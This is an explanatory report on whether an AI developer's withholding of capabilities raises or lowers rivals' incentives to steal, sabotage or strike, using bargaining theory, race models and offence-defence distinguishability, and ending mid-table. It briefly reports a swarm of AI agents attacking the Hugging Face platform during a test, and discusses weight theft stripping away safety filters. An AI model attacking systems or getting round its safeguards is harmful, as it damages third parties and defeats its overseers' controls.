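# Whether an AI developer that withholds capabilities changes its rivals' incentives to attack

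## What does it mean to hold back an AI capability, and what could a rival do about it?

An AI capability is something useful that a model can do, such as finding security flaws in software or predicting how a mutation will change a virus. A developer withholds a capability when it chooses not to build, release, sell or permit the use of one that it has or could have. Developers usually do this because they fear misuse, since a model that finds flaws for a bank's security team will also find them for a criminal. The practice dates to at least 2019, when the American company OpenAI declined to publish a text generator called GPT-2. The risk of misuse grew sharply in 2026, when models began to outdo all but the most skilled humans at breaking into software.

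Capabilities like these bring money or military power, so withholding them also matters to the developer's rivals, the companies and states that lose if the developer or its government gains. A rival might feel less threatened by a developer that holds back, and leave it alone. Or it might suspect that the developer is hiding something, or decide that the withheld capability is worth taking. The rival's response depends largely on what the developer has held back, because "we are not releasing this" can describe very different situations.

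### Forms of withholding

At one extreme, the developer never trains the capability into the model, so in principle there is nothing to hide or steal. The builders of Evo 2, a model trained on about 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, left viruses that can infect human cells out of the training data. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, the omission weakened the model's predictions about human viruses.

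Leaving a skill out of training works less cleanly with general-purpose language models. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and said it had intentionally avoided training the model on cyber tasks (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model still improved substantially at them because it had become more capable in general. Quartz (2026) reports that in one set of tests Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, against 80% for Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic restricts because of its hacking skill. Opus 5 turned its findings into working exploits in only 4 challenges, against 13 for Mythos 5. A model can therefore acquire part of a skill that its developer chose not to teach it. It is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the omitted training, since Mythos 5 may simply be the stronger model.

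A developer can also try to remove a capability from a finished model. The nearest example is from April 2026, when Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce Claude Opus 4.7's cyber skills while leaving its other skills alone. Anthropic did this during training, so it was trying to suppress the skills as the model developed rather than remove them afterward.

A developer can also keep a complete model inside the company. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, internally from 24 February 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the model's technical documentation. It announced the model on 7 April. During those six weeks, a rival relying on Anthropic's announcements would have underestimated what the company had.

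*Selective access* means giving a capability to chosen users while denying it to everyone else. Anthropic moved Mythos Preview into this category when it announced the model, giving a group of technology companies and maintainers of critical software access for defensive work through *Project Glasswing* (2026).

In a release with refusals, everyone gets the model, but the model or a filter around it declines certain requests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 this way on 9 June 2026. Separate AI systems called classifiers watch for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model. When a classifier triggers, which on average happens in under 5% of sessions, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to rule out every trick for getting past the filters, and aims to make such tricks slow and costly enough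 to catch. A usage ban is a weaker restriction because the developer's terms forbid a use that the model would still carry out, so enforcement depends on the developer noticing breaches.

Fable 5 is also a clear example of a *latent capability*, an unused capability that its holder could bring into use. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted for approved users, so the hacking skill that the public cannot reach in Fable 5 is still present in it. The time needed to make a latent capability usable is its *breakout time*, which could be as short as the time it takes to switch off a filter, or as long as a new training run if the developer never trained the capability.

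Two other forms of holding back do not fit neatly on this scale. One is to keep a discovery secret while releasing the model that made it, or a later one. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, but kept the methods secret. The other is to slow down, by starting the next training run later or making the next model smaller than the developer could afford. This delays the capability itself instead of restricting access to one that already exists. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might avoid provoking a war over AI, mentions two more drastic versions that others have proposed: deliberately preserving an international balance of AI capabilities, and never building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) at all.

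Withholding, in the sense used here, is a developer's own choice. Three days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic cut off all customers' access to it and to Mythos 5 to comply with a US export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, as the digital-policy project CADE reported in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order targeting foreign-national access* (2026). This was not withholding, because the government made the choice, though the effect may look much the same to a rival abroad.

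### GPT-2, the early test case

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and could continue almost any text in a plausible style. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the model to generate deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data.

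OpenAI then began a *staged release*, which it defined as the gradual release of a family of models over time, with pauses to study the effects of each. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, came out in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Selected partners had the larger versions early. The staging slowed publication but did not slow development, since the full model existed from the first day.

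OpenAI admitted at the start that other researchers could reproduce its work, but said it hoped to limit how many would and to allow time for discussion. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type more than five times as large. The AI company Hugging Face and a partnership between the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had also adopted staged releases. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University set out to rebuild the full-size model in *OpenGPT-2*. They published the weights of their version, arguing that OpenAI's strategy worked only if replication was hard.

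Opinion was split on whether withholding the model had been worthwhile. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body whose members include OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that it was a useful experiment. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown replicators, objected in the same article that it had slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far and acknowledged that motivated actors can replicate a language model without any release.

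GPT-2 is weak evidence about attack. Mostly researchers and companies responded to it, and the model had little military value, so nobody had much reason to respond with theft or bombing. But copying, racing and imitation all began within six months.

### What a rival can do

From here on, *attack* means a hostile act against the developer or its state: theft, sabotage, cyberattack or military strike. A rival also has several options that are not attacks.

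| Response | What the rival does | Attack? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distillation | Trains its own model on the outputs of the developer's model, to copy its abilities | Yes, where the rival evades the developer's bans or blocks to do it |
| Weight theft | Copies the model weights, and so has the model | Yes |
| Sabotage | Corrupts training data, ruins a training run or disables a data centre | Yes |
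| Strike | Uses military force on data centres, power supplies or people | Yes |
| Sanctions | Cuts the developer or its country off from trade, finance or supplies | No |
| Racing | Speeds up its own development | No |
| Holding back too | Withholds a similar capability of its own | No |

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is hard to classify. Every user of a model collects its outputs, and training on them with the developer's permission harms nobody. But Anthropic forbids using distillation to build competing models and says it has caught large-scale attempts in authoritarian countries. A rival that disguises its requests to get around such a ban is taking something the developer has refused to give.

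Distillation can be hard to prove. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that experts doubted the charge because Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks, too little time to collect the data, train a model and release it. Here, too, the threat of sanctions came from the government of Fable 5's developer, but a rival state could also threaten sanctions against that developer.

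Unlike distillation, weight theft does not require a model that answers questions, and it yields more. Fable 5's classifiers are separate systems placed around the model, so someone who copied only the weights would presumably get the model without them. Weights can also leak without a hostile state's involvement. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, planning to release the weights later. They leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

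A rival company can also respond by holding back its own model. On 7 May 2026, a month after Anthropic's restricted preview of Mythos, OpenAI began giving a small group of vetted security teams access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security tasks. The Machine Herald (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed Anthropic's approach only days earlier. The timing is consistent with imitation, but OpenAI faced the same misuse problem with its own model and might have restricted it anyway.

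### Why a state might strike first

The most dangerous of these responses belong mainly to states, and the study of war supplies the terms for them. A *preventive attack* is one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker, and the target stronger, later. A state that bombs a neighbour's half-built reactor, years before the neighbour could have a nuclear weapon, is attacking preventively. (A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, answers an assault that looks imminent.)

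In a *security dilemma*, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950, the steps one side takes to make itself safer make the other side less safe, even if neither wants a fight. Suppose a country trains an AI to find the flaws in its own power grid's software. A neighbour whose grid runs on the same software now has to worry that those flaws could be used against it, whatever the first country intended.

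With AI, the most extreme worry is that one state gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that it could impose its will on every other state. An AI that let one country disable all its rivals' nuclear weapons before they could fire would give it such an advantage. Patell and Guest stress that this may never be possible, because the holder would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level, but they argue that foreign governments may act on the fear anyway. A government that believes a rival will soon be able to destroy it as a state might risk even nuclear war to prevent that. Or it might race to keep pace, taking more reckless risks with its own AI.

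Private ownership of the developer may not reassure rivals. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company. The military researchers treated the laboratory's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Why the effect of withholding is hard to predict

Patell and Guest study a related question. They use "restraint" to mean a government's decision not to threaten other states' survival, even if it comes to own AI that would let it do so. Withholding, by contrast, is a developer's decision about the AI itself. For now, withholding a capability removes some of the threat it poses. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5's filters stopped it from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, at least when the testers did not try to evade the filters. A foreign hospital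 or ministry therefore has less to fear from criminals.

A rival government weighing a preventive attack, though, considers what the developer or its state could do in a few years. A capability behind a filter or kept inside the company still counts in full, and a promise not to use it reassures the rival only as far as the rival trusts it. A capability that was never trained ought to count for less, but only if the rival can tell that it is missing. The Opus 5 figures show that even an honest statement about training can be a poor guide to what a model can do, and hidden training data makes it harder still for outsiders to judge. A rival that cannot tell what a model can do may assume the worst or miss a real danger.

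Withholding also changes what a rival can get without attacking. While a capability is on sale, a foreign company or ministry can often buy it or study its outputs. Once the developer restricts it, the rival has to build it, steal it or wait. The wait is sometimes short. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months passed between Anthropic's judgement that no existing safeguards were good enough for a model like Mythos and the release of a public version. But that version came with its hacking skills locked, so a rival that wanted those skills would have gained little by waiting.

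## When does holding back weaken a rival's reason to attack, and when does it strengthen it?

Fighting destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so almost any war leaves both worse off than some settlement would have. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, found essentially two explanations for why rational states still fail to settle. States may know things about their own strength or resolve that the other side does not, and have reasons to bluff. Or they may see a good settlement but not sign it, because one of them would later have an incentive to break it. Political scientists call this second obstacle a *commitment problem*, and Fearon attributed preventive war to it.

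### Why a coming shift in power can cause war

A rising state and its declining neighbour would both prefer peace to war if the rising state could reliably guarantee not to exploit its strength later. But both know, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, that the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state dominates. The declining state may therefore attack while it still can, even if neither government is mistaken about anything.

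Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced preventive wars to shifts in power that are both large and fast. As an invented example, suppose two states have 100 units of value to divide, 20 this year and 80 in later years. A war would give everything to the winner and cost each side 10. The declining state would win today with probability 0.6, so it expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting now. Next year its chance will be only 0.2, and it would expect 0.2 × 80 − 10 = 6 from a war over the remaining 80. The rising state will therefore never have to give it more than 6 later. Even with all 20 of this year's units, the declining state would get only 26, about half of what it expects from fighting. It therefore attacks, although both sides would have done better with any peaceful split that gave it between 50 and 70. If its chance were going to fall only to 0.55, it could expect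 34 later, and the rising state could make up the other 16 from this year's 20.

For AI, this suggests that a developer's good intentions matter less than how much its work will shift power, and how quickly. A developer can make the shift smaller by never training a capability, or slower by delaying its next training run. Filtering a capability it has already trained does neither. The filter only adds a promise to withhold the capability, and that promise comes from the company, while the rival mostly fears the company's government.

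Secrecy about capabilities strengthens a rival's reason to attack. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied states that choose whether to arm, and found that war is possible only when the arming state has private information about its capabilities, according to a summary in Emery, Park and Trager (2022), *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. If the rival could see the state arming, its threat to attack would usually be enough to prevent the arming. By the same reasoning, a developer that lacks a capability is fairly safe if its rivals can see that, but if they can't, it may be in as much danger as a developer that has the capability.

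The theory does not explain how fighting solves a commitment problem short of destroying one of the states, a gap that Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) tried to fill. This matters here because bombing a data centre would delay an AI project, but the engineers would still know how to rebuild it, and the rival would face the same fear again a year or two later.

### A rule for the rival's choice

Little of this theory deals with a developer that holds back, so the arithmetic from here on is an illustration with made-up values. Let s be the chance that an attack works, q the rival's estimate that it will suffer the loss if it waits, L the size of that loss, and c the cost of attacking, including retaliation. A rival that waits expects to lose q × L. A rival that attacks pays c for certain and still expects to lose (1 − s) × q × L, because the attack may fail. Attacking is the cheaper option when

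s × q × L > c

With s = 0.5, L = 100 and c = 10, the rival attacks if q is above 0.2.

Withholding capabilities mainly affects q. Suppose the rival puts q at 0.1 if the developer's restraint is real, since the developer might still change its mind, and at 0.4 if the restraint hides a secret programme. A rival that thinks the two equally likely puts q at 0.25, which is above the threshold of 0.2, so it attacks. To bring q below the threshold, it must be more than two-thirds confident that the restraint is real, which is a lot of trust to place in a foreign company's announcement.

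The trust that peace requires depends heavily on what an attack costs:

| Cost of attacking (c) | Attack pays if q is above | Trust in the restraint that keeps the rival from attacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.1 | Complete |
| 10 | 0.2 | More than two-thirds |
| 15 | 0.3 | More than one-third |
| 20 | 0.4 | None |

At a cost of 20, the rival does not gain by attacking even if it is sure that a secret programme exists. At a cost of 5, attacking breaks even for the rival even if it fully trusts that no such programme exists.

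The bottom of the table fits an open missile strike on a nuclear power better than it fits sabotage. Karl Mueller makes a related point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He divides the ways of averting a preventive attack into protection, threats of punishment, and reassurance. In the terms used here, protection lowers s, punishment raises c, and reassurance lowers q. But cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations may stay covert, and a state cannot credibly threaten to punish an attacker it cannot identify. Withholding is a form of reassurance, so it is probably least effective against the cheap, deniable attacks that would tempt a rival most.

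The loss L also depends on what a government believes. In the same collection, Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, will not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Nobody could test a disarming first strike under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, randomised movements or systems cut off from every network. If this is right, L is much smaller than national destruction, and a strike on a nuclear-armed state would almost never be worth it. Mueller accepts that a disarming strike may be a fantasy but points out that leaders act on what they believe. If a government doubles its estimate of L from 100 to 200, the value of q at which it attacks falls by half.

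It is uncertain whether China's leaders expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, treats this as a premise that still needs testing. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge preventive war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms. RAND's summary of the study adds that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to attack preventively especially strong, or could discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they cannot measure.

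The simple rule assumes that a failed attack changes nothing, but a developer that survives one might well abandon its restraint, or its government might end it. This favours restraint, because a rival that believes the restraint is real risks destroying it by attacking. Suppose a failed attack pushes q up to 0.4 whatever the developer was doing before. The rival that was evenly split now expects to lose 10 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 30 by attacking and only 25 by waiting, so it waits. It would attack only if its trust fell below one-third, rather than below two-thirds as under the simple rule.

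### The motive to steal

A rival that wants to steal a capability from a developer makes a different calculation. Let t be the chance that the theft works, G what the rival gains from having the capability beyond what it could get openly, and k the expected loss from attempting the theft, including the risk of being caught. Theft is worthwhile when t × G > k. The motive comes from G, not from fear of the developer, and G rises when the developer stops selling the capability.

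Withdrawing a model from sale can remove a rival's reason to bomb the developer but give it a reason to steal the model. Suppose a developer sells a model with strong hacking skills to anyone who pays. The rival worries about attacks by other customers and puts q at 0.3, so a strike is worth 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15, more than its cost of 10. The rival gains little by stealing something it can buy, so let G be 10, t be 0.3 and k be 6. A theft is then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, less than its cost of 6. If the developer now restricts the model to a few trusted users, the rival faces fewer attackers and q falls to 0.15. A strike is then worth 7.5, less than its cost. But the rival can no longer buy the skills, so G rises to 40 and a theft is worth 12, twice its cost.

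Whether this happens depends largely on how the developer withholds the capability. If it never trained the capability, copying the weights brings a rival no direct gain, and the motives to steal and to strike both weaken. If the capability is in the weights but behind an external filter, as in Claude Fable 5, a thief gets it in full. Rival companies cannot order air strikes, so only the theft rule matters for them. On these assumptions, a developer that withholds something valuable has more to fear from rival companies than one that sells it.

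The motives to steal and to strike also interact. A rival that has stolen the weights has less to fear from the developer's own copy, so a successful theft may remove its reason to strike. A spy inside the developer's network could also discover whether the restraint is real.

### Warning time

In practice, the rival can watch the developer and attack later if the restraint ends, as long as it notices in time. The analysis so far has left out this option by assuming that the rival must either attack now or never attack. The breakout time determines whether waiting is a useful option.

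With q at 0.25 and the original values, the evenly split rival attacks if it has no prospect of warning. Attacking now means a loss of 10 plus an expected loss of 12.5, or 22.5 in all, while waiting means an expected loss of 25. An 80% chance of noticing a breakout early enough to attack then would change its choice. If a loss is coming and the rival notices in time, it loses 10 by attacking and still has an even chance of losing 100, so its expected loss is 60 rather than 100. The expected loss from waiting falls to 0.25 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60) = 17, so the rival waits, although its trust in the developer has not changed. With these values, a 25% chance of timely warning makes waiting as good as attacking.

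Research on older weapons supports the same conclusion. Emery and colleagues report that Bas and Coe (2016) modelled a strong state with imperfect information about a rival's arms programme. In that model, the programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than its existence does.

How much warning a rival gets depends on how the developer withholds a capability. To add a skill it never trained, a developer would need a large training run that uses a lot of electricity, which outsiders might notice. They almost certainly wouldn't notice the developer switching off a filter or starting to use a finished model in-house, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

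A short breakout time is especially dangerous when the side that acts first wins. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev explain, Powell treated a first-strike advantage as equivalent to a large, rapid shift in power, because a state that does not strike first lets the advantage pass to its opponent. An AI that could paralyse an enemy's air defences would create this situation even if its owner had never used it.

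### What formal models of the race add

Several researchers have modelled AI competition mathematically. Their models mostly concern how fast competitors move and how much they neglect safety, and they help show how a rival might interpret a competitor's lead.

Emery and colleagues model two competitors that start with randomly assigned capability levels. Each decides how much to spend on safety. Spending more lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt both, but it also lowers the spender's chance of winning. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves the odds of victory. Emery and colleagues compare cases in which nobody knows the capability levels, each side knows only its own, or everyone knows both.

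In Emery and colleagues' model, more decisive races, in which a small lead is more likely to bring victory, are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones under most parameter values. Public knowledge of capabilities makes competitors relax if they are far apart, but leads them to cut corners to win if they are close. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had earlier concluded that public knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but in their model the slightest lead guaranteed victory. Emery and colleagues find that this conclusion holds only when decisiveness is high, and that at lower levels public knowledge makes the race safer.

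A developer that hides its capabilities might therefore prevent a sprint if its rival is close behind, and might provoke one if the rival is far behind and does not know it. Emery and colleagues do not draw this conclusion about withholding. They note that a rival may attack to prevent a shift in power, but they set attacks aside to concentrate on accidents.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, uses a simpler model in which two identical countries choose between a baseline strategy and a faster one that neglects risk. In the basic version, they choose once, at the same time, and exactly one of them builds AGI. The other gets a smaller benefit from adopting the technology later. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste, both countries tend to accelerate, even when both would gain by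 slowing down together. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

In this game, a country that holds back alone improves the other's chance of winning. But the model assumes that both countries have the same information, so neither can conceal a programme, and that neither can steal from or sabotage the other. It also assumes that governments steer the companies, which leaves out a company that holds back while its government wants it to hurry.

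*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each either pause or race. One country can be ahead, and the damage from uncontrolled superintelligence can exceed the prize for winning. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both countries pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it less and are nearly level. Between these cases are Trust, in which each would pause if it could be sure that the other would, and Subversion, in which the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to overtake it. Subversion is bad for a restrained developer because the leader's caution gives its rival a chance to overtake. But the rival still responds by racing, since this model doesn't include attacks either.

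The developer's own beliefs can add to the pressure. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a competitor that thinks its AI is safer than its rival's. Let π be the chance that a competitor's AGI turns out to be aligned (that it does what its makers intend), V the prize, D the damage if it is not aligned, and I the investment. The gain from leading rather than following is then

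π(self) × V − I + D × (π(self) − π(rival))

The paper calls the last term a "Saviour Premium". If D is 100 and a developer rates its own chance of alignment at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.6, its incentive to get there first rises by 30 units. Developers that withhold capabilities for safety are likely to consider themselves safer than their rivals. A rival government could reasonably conclude that such a developer will be careful about what it releases and in a great hurry to stay ahead.

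### How large a lead is safe?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he calls for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. He proposes outside evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to only the first of these steps on its own, so most of the proposed restraint depends on other companies and states.

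Amodei also warns in the essay that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China. He argues that democracies should therefore keep that lead "as large as possible". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backs restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, along with stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

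The problem with this limit, according to Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, is that nobody knows when the lead is large enough. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer, though they seemed to assume that larger is always better. Benchmarks do not resolve the question, because Americans who see China trailing on them worry instead about its electricity, talent or data. Qian responds to each of these worries. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into AI. A developer or government that waits to feel safe before slowing down may therefore wait indefinitely.

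The United States' estimated lead over China seems large enough to let it hold back. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about 6 to 7 months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American ones closely by distilling models, copying proven methods and so on. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts US AI computing power at about nine times China's.

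An American lead that reassures Washington may alarm Beijing. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop, but warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were nearing AGI might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. China's state-run *Global Times*, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, read Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". A Chinese official who takes that statement at face value has to assume that L is very large.

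The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies Roussel and colleagues' model to Amodei's essay and places it in the Subversion case, where a cautious leader tries to block a rival that will not stop. The article argues that this situation ends when the rival comes to fear catastrophe more, not when its chip supply shrinks. That seems too strong, since in the model a rival with almost no chance of winning has little reason to race. But the model omits the option of attacking, which a rival shut out of the race by chip controls still has.

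In the race models, a wide and well-known gap often calms the competition because the side behind gives up or eases off. In the bargaining theory, however, a side that expects to fall much further behind has a reason to fight now. The race models concern the current gap, while preventive attack depends on how the gap is about to change. Even a small lead is therefore dangerous if it could suddenly double, but a lead that has stayed the same for years gives the weaker side little reason to hurry, even if it is uncomfortable.

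Slowing development should therefore reassure a rival more than delaying releases does. ChinaTalk discusses a scenario in which American companies keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. Chinese companies would then have fewer new models to learn from, so the actual gap in capabilities would probably hold and might widen. Beijing would be unable to see the newest American models, which would keep improving and be harder to catch by any means except theft.

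## Can offensive AI be told apart from defensive AI?

A developer that gives up only the threatening uses of its AI and keeps the protective ones can reassure its rivals without anyone losing a defence, but only if outsiders can tell the two kinds of use apart. Political scientists argued about the same problem with tanks, forts and submarines long before AI.

### Jervis's four worlds

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis used two variables to explain why the security dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others.

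The *offence-defence balance* is whether attacking or defending is easier for a given investment. If a dollar of defence cancels more than a dollar of offence, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race dies down. The balance also affects crises, because waiting is dangerous for both sides if the one that strikes first usually wins.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell whether a state's weapons and policies only protect it or also let it attack. A line of forts, for example, makes a country safer but can't be used to invade another. Where states have options like this, they can protect themselves without frightening their neighbours, and the security dilemma almost disappears.

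Together, the two variables produce four possible worlds:

| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Offence and defence look alike** | The most dangerous world. Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors, and striking first pays. | The security dilemma remains, but states can usually be safe without matching every rival weapon. Jervis thinks most of history looked like this. |
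| **Offence and defence look different** | Peaceful states can arm without threatening anyone and get warning of an attack, but aggression can still succeed. | The safest world. Aggressors reveal themselves by what they buy, and attacks usually fail. |

Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous world, largely because its leaders expected quick victories for whoever attacked first. Trenches and machine guns turned out to favour the defender. Jervis thinks that if the leaders had understood their own weapons, they could have lived in the safest world instead.

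He expects three benefits when offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart, provided that defence is at least as strong as offence. Peaceful states can recognise each other by their weapons. A future attacker gives warning, because it has to build offensive forces first and can rarely do so quickly or in secret. And states can agree to ban the weapons that are useful for attack and keep their defences. A rival deciding whether to strike an AI developer would see less danger if it could recognise the developer as peaceful, and could wait more safely if it expected warning of an attack.

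Even if offensive AI could be clearly told apart from defensive AI, a state's choice between them would not necessarily reveal its intentions. Jervis notes that a peaceful state may want offensive weapons to retake lost territory or help an ally, and *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) adds that the threat of a counter-offensive can deter an attack. Aggressors also want defences. Hitler built a line of forts in the west, and in 1936 his foreign minister predicted that Central European countries would change their policies once they realised that France could no longer enter Germany.

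### Which end of the weapon

Diplomats at the disarmament talks between the world wars spent much of their time trying to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought the task was hopeless, because the answer depended on which end of the weapon a person was facing. France's foreign minister also believed that any weapon could serve either purpose, and concluded that one had to ask about the owner's intentions.

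Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that even if the line is blurred, there are clear cases on both sides. Jervis largely agrees. Forts and fixed guns are defensive because they cannot cross a border. Weapons that break through fortifications are mainly offensive, and most delegates could agree that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive too.

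Many weapons are hard to classify as offensive or defensive because their role depends on circumstances. Egypt needed anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to cover its troops when it attacked Israel in 1973. Nuclear deterrence reverses the usual labels. A system that shields cities from missiles looks threatening because its owner could then attack without fearing retaliation.

Mobility, Jervis's clearest test, does not work for software, because a model that can search a country's own code for flaws can search any other code it obtains, unmodified. Surprise is a more useful test. An undisclosed flaw helps an attacker only until defenders learn of it, so hoarding flaws looks offensive and reporting them looks defensive. But this test classifies what the model's owner does, and the model itself may be identical in both cases.

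### Military or civilian?

A rival may not know whether an AI system is military at all, let alone whether it is for attack or defence. Alan Hickey of OpenAI argues in *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) that the question of military use comes first. Calling a stock of computer chips offensive or defensive makes little sense, but a rival can at least ask whether an army is using it.

Hickey builds on work by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023), who apply distinguishability to military and civilian technology. They compare how the two versions differ physically, in development and in deployment, and consider how long it would take to convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship on all these counts.

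Their other measure is *integration*, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. When distinguishability is low, inspectors must look more closely to catch cheating. When integration is high, close inspection exposes many secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
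| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s, early satellites. Agreements face few technical obstacles. | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles. States reach agreements but limit inspections or rely on their own intelligence. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements can work with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope. | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since the 1970s. Agreements almost always fail. |

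The one agreement in the bottom-right group, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. Satellites show how a technology can end up in that group. In the late 1950s satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could identify most Soviet ones. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to restrict anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time.

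Changes in design and deployment can make a technology's uses easier to tell apart, as happened with rockets. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. It later put its missiles in hardened silos and built different, larger rockets for space, which made the two much easier to distinguish.

Vaynman and Volpe studied whether states could make treaties, not whether they attacked each other, and many other factors affect both outcomes. But a rival judging a developer's restraint has much the same problem as a treaty inspector, usually with less access.

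### Where AI falls

AI belongs in the bottom-right group, as both Hickey's analysis and Vaynman and Volpe's own forecast suggest. Integration is high because armies and companies use the same general-purpose models for many kinds of work. Distinguishability is low on each of the four counts. A model is a fairly small file with no distinctive shape. Civilian and military versions can share the same expensive initial training. Both can run in ordinary data centres, and converting one to the other can require only some cheap extra training on specialised data or the removal of a filter.

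*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same two measures and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further and calls civilian and military AI research completely inseparable. It contrasts AI with nuclear technology, where power stations use low-enriched uranium and weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. But the same enrichment plant can make both kinds of uranium, which makes the contrast less sharp. Nuclear agreements were possible partly because inspectors could enter these plants without learning much about the rest of a country's armed forces.

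Some AI systems are easy to classify, so "completely inseparable" is also too strong for AI. A system that steers a missile is plainly military, and software suited to a drone may be poor at office work. The general models that the leading companies sell are harder to classify, and most withholding involves these models.

### What a rival could see at each level

Hickey divides an AI system into four levels and rates how easily military use can be separated from civilian use at each. The table below gives Hickey's ratings, but its last column is partly inferred from the discussion behind them.

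| Level | Distinguishability | What a rival could see |
| --- | --- | --- |
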